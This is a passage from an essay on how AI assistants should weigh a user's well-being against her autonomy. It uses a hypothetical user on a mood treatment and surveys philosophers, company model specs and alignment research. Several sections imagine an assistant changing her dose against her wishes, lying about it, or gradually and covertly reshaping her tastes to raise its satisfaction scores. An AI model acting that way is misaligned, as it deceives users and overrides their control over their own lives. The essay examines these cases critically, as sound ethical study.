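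Yudkowsky chose not to start from each individual's volition separately because an infant, or a person with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, might turn out not to want the rescue that nearly everyone else would want for them. The same problem would arise if a treatment removed all of Mara's curiosity, since her own extrapolated wishes might not include getting it back. Letting other people's wishes count would solve this, but it exposes Mara to a majority that may find her life distasteful. A correspondent objected to that coercion. Yudkowsky replied that a collective procedure could later hand power to individuals, while an individual one could never be reversed, but he admitted that he wasn't sure.

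He also thought the machine would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. A rule that improved Mara's life for reasons nobody gave her might be good for her, but she couldn't recognise it as hers.

### Joy without a discovery

The futurist Greg Stock once predicted that pills would reproduce the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) records his reply that he expected such pills to be possible and would make sure never to take them. He thought a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it. He felt the same about art, and saw no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room with no one to see them.

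This is close to Kagan's hybrid theory. Of Mara's possible lives, only life C, in which she is off the treatment and loves learning, has both.

But Yudkowsky was explaining where he wanted to steer the future, not what makes a life good for the person living it. He said that becoming a pleasure centre in a vat would waste humanity's potential, but someone could agree and still think that the pleasure centre was doing very well. His refusal of the pill is a good reason for an AI system not to give it to him, but it is no reason to take Mara's away. An AI system pursuing any target in the table that takes preferences into account would respect his refusal.

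In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a world in which technology has solved the practical problems and people can reshape their own minds. Machines do all the necessary work, and many pastimes lose their point too. For example, nobody needs to exercise to stay fit if a drug has the same effect. Bostrom treats pleasure as the first thing such a world could offer, and thinks people are too quick to dismiss it. He then adds other values that could survive there. Experience could be richer, with people enjoying beauty or understanding rather than just feeling good. They could do things for their own sake, take on artificial purposes as players do in a game, and keep up traditions and relationships in which their own part matters.

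In a world like that, Mara wouldn't have to choose between pleasure and knowledge. A better treatment might leave her as happy as she is now and also let her enjoy learning, with 9 points of pleasure and 5 each of knowledge and achievement. That life would be worth 19 on the simple list, more than A, B or C, and a hedonist wouldn't object to it. But the assistant would have to change her tastes as well as her mood. Achievement would also be harder if a machine could do everything better, but people still run marathons even though cars are faster.

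### Opportunities, roles and the company behind the assistant

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, Alex John London and Hoda Heidari (2024) apply Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach to AI. They hold that a system meaningfully benefits someone when it increases her ability to pursue her life plans and well-being while respecting her basic rights. They contrast this with ways a system can wrong a person, including unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination.

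If an assistant lowered Mara's dose against her wishes to make her study, that would be paternalism, and if it then told her the dose was unchanged, it would also be deceiving her. Domination is less obvious because it requires no bad act. An assistant that could change Mara's mood whenever it judged best would have power over her even if it never used it, and she could reasonably want the final say to stay with her or with a clinic that answers to her. None of these complaints depends on whether knowledge is good for her, so an assistant could promote the right goods and still wrong her.

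This approach gives a great deal of weight to Mara's own plan, which is to go on as she is. The assistant could help by managing her prescriptions well and telling her about alternatives. It is less clear whether the assistant should protect a capability she doesn't plan to use, such as her ability to concentrate. This is Claassen's problem again, except that an assistant that talks to Mara every day would notice her concentration failing long before any official did.

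*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues, 2024) treats alignment as a relationship among the assistant, its user, its developer and society, in which the assistant can go wrong by favouring one party at another's expense. Suppose the company behind Mara's assistant earns more when she stays on the treatment. The assistant's advice to continue might be correct, and also exactly what she wants to hear, but she would have less reason to trust it. Mara's relative has his own interests too, but unlike the assistant, he isn't advising a million other people in the same direction.

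In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean to them, that people construct preferences from those values, and that some values may not fit on a single scale. They propose aligning an AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these standards.

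On this view, the same conduct might be right for one system and wrong for another. A school's tutoring system can set Mara homework because she joined a class where setting homework is the tutor's job. The system that controls her dose has no such role, and would overstep by making her next dose depend on reading a chapter. The view doesn't settle what a general assistant should do, because people disagree about whether its role is more like a secretary's or a friend's. Those who negotiated the standards would have to decide how much nagging is acceptable from a friend.

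In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for richer models of value that separate enduring values from fleeting preferences, and they want AI systems and institutions to serve those values without imposing one vision of flourishing. This approach would help someone who scrolls through videos until two in the morning and wishes she didn't. But it doesn't help explain what Mara might be missing, because her indifference to knowledge isn't fleeting and her attachment to the treatment may be her most enduring value.

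### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The two companies that make the most widely used assistants have had to choose, and both have published their choices. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

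Claude's makers ask it to consider a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and well-being. Considering well-being means giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Users keep the right to make decisions about their own lives. If a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it thinks is mistaken, Claude may say so but should try to fix it that way.

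Anthropic applies reflective endorsement mainly to dependence. Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it unless this is in their genuine interest, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve her programming, Claude shouldn't do all of it for her. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because he adds to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

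The programming case is like the geology student's case, but it turns out better. Learning to program might be good for the user, but Anthropic doesn't want Claude to press it on her. By the same standard, Mara's reliance on the treatment is acceptable because she has thought about it and endorses it.

Other parts of the document leave more room for objective goods. Claude may also hold back where it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in a person's interest, and Anthropic doesn't define that interest. To serve people's long-term well-being without imposing its own view of what is good for them, Claude should draw on accumulated human wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. Anthropic summarises that wisdom by listing honesty, real connection with others and "supporting a person's growth" as signs of care, and moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. Growth and connection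 could both appear on an objective list. This causes no difficulty with most users, because they want to grow and to have friends. With Mara, Claude would have to decide whether supporting her growth means offering her a course once, mentioning it now and then, or dropping the subject.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presented benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. OpenAI published a revision on 29 October, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revised Spec's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human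 agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against two faults. A model that takes instructions literally, or aims at immediate approval, will fail people in situations they didn't foresee. A model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own and risks paternalism. OpenAI therefore wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked or to a chance to think longer. For example, a model can warn a user that they might regret sending an angry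 email. But it must not treat its prediction of what they might decide as a decision they have already made.

That last rule uses the fourth target in a limited way. The model may forecast what a better-informed user would want, but it may only mention the forecast, not act on it. If Mara's assistant confidently predicted that she would love geology after six months off the treatment, it would have a reason to tell her so, but not to lower the dose. OpenAI's rule has much the same effect as Yudkowsky's rule for friends, but it applies to the model.

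Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The angry email is a relatively easy case because its writer will regret it by his own standards within a day, whereas Mara may never regret anything. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed most of what the old Spec contained about loving humanity and being curious, which the company had classed as style guidance. An assistant that cared about Mara might notice that she was drifting away from her friends, even if nothing she asked for depended on them, but it might also nag her about geology. According to Mowshowitz, users can still override principles that OpenAI places at the user level, so Mara could presumably tell the assistant to stop making suggestions.

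Both companies have to tell helpful reliance from harmful reliance, and OpenAI has tried to measure the difference. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces a benchmark for emotional reliance alongside others for mental health. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that an update to ChatGPT's default model cut the share of unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. The experts are well suited to judging how to respond to someone in distress. Their role is less clear when a contented adult, on reflection, prefers talking to a machine, because they would need a view about whether friendship is good for people who don't want it.

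### Scoring models on flourishing

Elizabeth Hilliard, Akshaya Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, built a benchmark from a list of seven goods:

- character and virtue
- close social relationships
- happiness and life satisfaction
- meaning and purpose
- mental and physical health
- financial and material stability
- faith and spirituality

One study put 1,229 questions to 28 language models and used other models to judge the answers. The best model scored 72 out of 100, and none did acceptably well on all seven dimensions. Scores were lowest on faith, character and meaning.

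The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores (the seventh root of their product), which prevents several good scores from making up for one very poor one. If a model scored 80 on six dimensions and 5 on faith, its ordinary average would be about 69, but its geometric mean would be about 54. A zero on any dimension would make the overall score zero.

This is a reasonable way to score an assistant that has to serve all kinds of people. As a formula for one person's well-being, it would be a strict version of the balancing theory. Life A would score about 2.1 for Mara (the cube root of 9 × 1 × 1) and life B about 5.3, and a contented atheist with no spiritual life would score zero. Hilliard and colleagues aren't committed to that, because they grade models' answers and not people's lives. But they count the same seven goods for every user, and their formula doesn't give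 faith less weight for a user who has no interest in it. An answer that suited Mara perfectly could lose points for leaving out meaning and purpose.

Another benchmark, *HumanAgencyBench* (Benjamin Sturgeon, Daniel Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), scores assistants on how well they support users' control over their own lives. It tests whether they ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating the user's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and keep social boundaries. The models of the time showed low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

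That mixed result shows how hard the balance is. Encouraging a user to learn serves her well if she wants to understand the subject. With someone like Mara, an assistant that kept encouraging her would be trying to change what she cares about, and it might gain credit for the encouragement but lose credit for trying to change her. A benchmark could separate the two by giving assistants the same request from two users, one who says she wants to learn and one who has considered it and said no. A developer could then see whether its model treats learning as an objective good or only as something people usually ask for.

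### Making people like what they get

Every version of the resonance constraint assumes that a person's tastes limit what can be good for her, but a system that can change those tastes can treat them as one more thing to adjust. For example, if Fred wants a diamond but has chosen an empty box, a helper could move the diamond into that box, while a more powerful helper could instead make Fred love empty boxes.

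Suppose that Mara's assistant adds up her goods over ten years and, on the narrow reading of the requirement, counts only those that engage her when she has them. If it leaves her in life A, she gets 9 points a year, or 90 in total. If it instead takes her off the treatment and reshapes her tastes, she has a wretched first year worth 2 points and then nine years in life C at 15 points each, for a total of 137. The requirement rules out life B, where learning doesn't engage her, but it permits reshaping her tastes, because she loves the knowledge by the time she has it.

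The same calculation could favor changing Vera in the opposite direction. If she values everything in her studious life, ten years of it are worth 160. A drug that gave her 20 points of pleasure a year and made her welcome it would bring her ten-year total to 182, even after a first year as bad as Mara's. So the constraint protected both women from goods that didn't suit them only as long as nobody could easily change what suited them. An assistant set to satisfy current preferences could succeed even more easily by teaching people to want less.

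Judging every option by the attitudes Mara has now would forbid a good teacher to interest her in anything new, and it would make permanent whatever tastes the treatment had given her. This rule might still seem safer, since it would count Life C only for its pleasure and value the ten years of change at 47 points against 90. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the general problem with a mathematical model in which a system's actions can change what the person wants. They compared eight possible aims for the system, and each either gave it a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious.

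That result suggests considering how a person's attitudes change, as well as which attitudes to count. Dworkin did this when he required approval to be genuine. His test would rule out a drug that made Mara love learning but allow a lecture that showed her what geologists do. An assistant's influence is often harder to classify. Over thousands of conversations, it could change Mara's attitudes a great deal while telling her only the truth, by choosing which truths to mention, when, and in what tone. She could examine each remark and find nothing wrong with it, because the influence would come from how the remarks were chosen.

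Asking the user for her endorsement afterwards doesn't help, because the assistant would have produced that too. The reflective endorsement that Anthropic relies on is good evidence about a user's reliance on a tool if the tool hasn't shaped her judgement, but much weaker evidence if it has, as may happen after years of daily advice.

Rosati's second tier suggests that, before changing anything, the assistant should describe the woman Mara might become and find out whether Mara, thinking calmly, cares what that woman would want for her. If she doesn't, the assistant would leave her tastes alone. But a system could get round this by taking small steps. Mara might agree to a slightly lower dose, become slightly more curious, agree to visit a museum and then to take a course, and after ten years be living a life that would have appalled her at the start. In Yudkowsky's terms, the short distances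 would add up to a long one. People also change this way without any machine, often for the better, but here the assistant would know from the beginning where the steps were leading, and Mara wouldn't.

So it should tell her. If it plans a series of suggestions because it expects them to change her, she can then accept or refuse the whole plan, knowing what each small step is for. This also fits OpenAI's rule, since the assistant would be offering its forecast rather than acting on it. Yudkowsky thought that how people arrive at a state matters too, and that a hidden puppet master makes an outcome worse even if nobody finds out. A hedonist may not agree that hidden influence makes Mara's life worse for her. He can still accept the rule, because a system allowed to secretly change what people enjoy could do enormous harm if its target were even slightly wrong, and nobody would still want to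 complain.

Developers can also reduce an assistant's incentive to change users' tastes. If a company trains an assistant on how satisfied its users are six months later, it rewards every method of raising satisfaction, including making users easier to please. The company could exclude the effects of any change in taste that the assistant caused, but it would then have to estimate what each user would have liked without the assistant. There may be no sensible answer for someone who has used an assistant since childhood.

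Mara's case is easier, because her treatment is reversible and the assistant could propose three months off it. If she agreed, she should write down before she starts what would count as the experiment going badly, and give the note to someone other than the assistant, because by the end she will probably approve of whichever life she is then leading.
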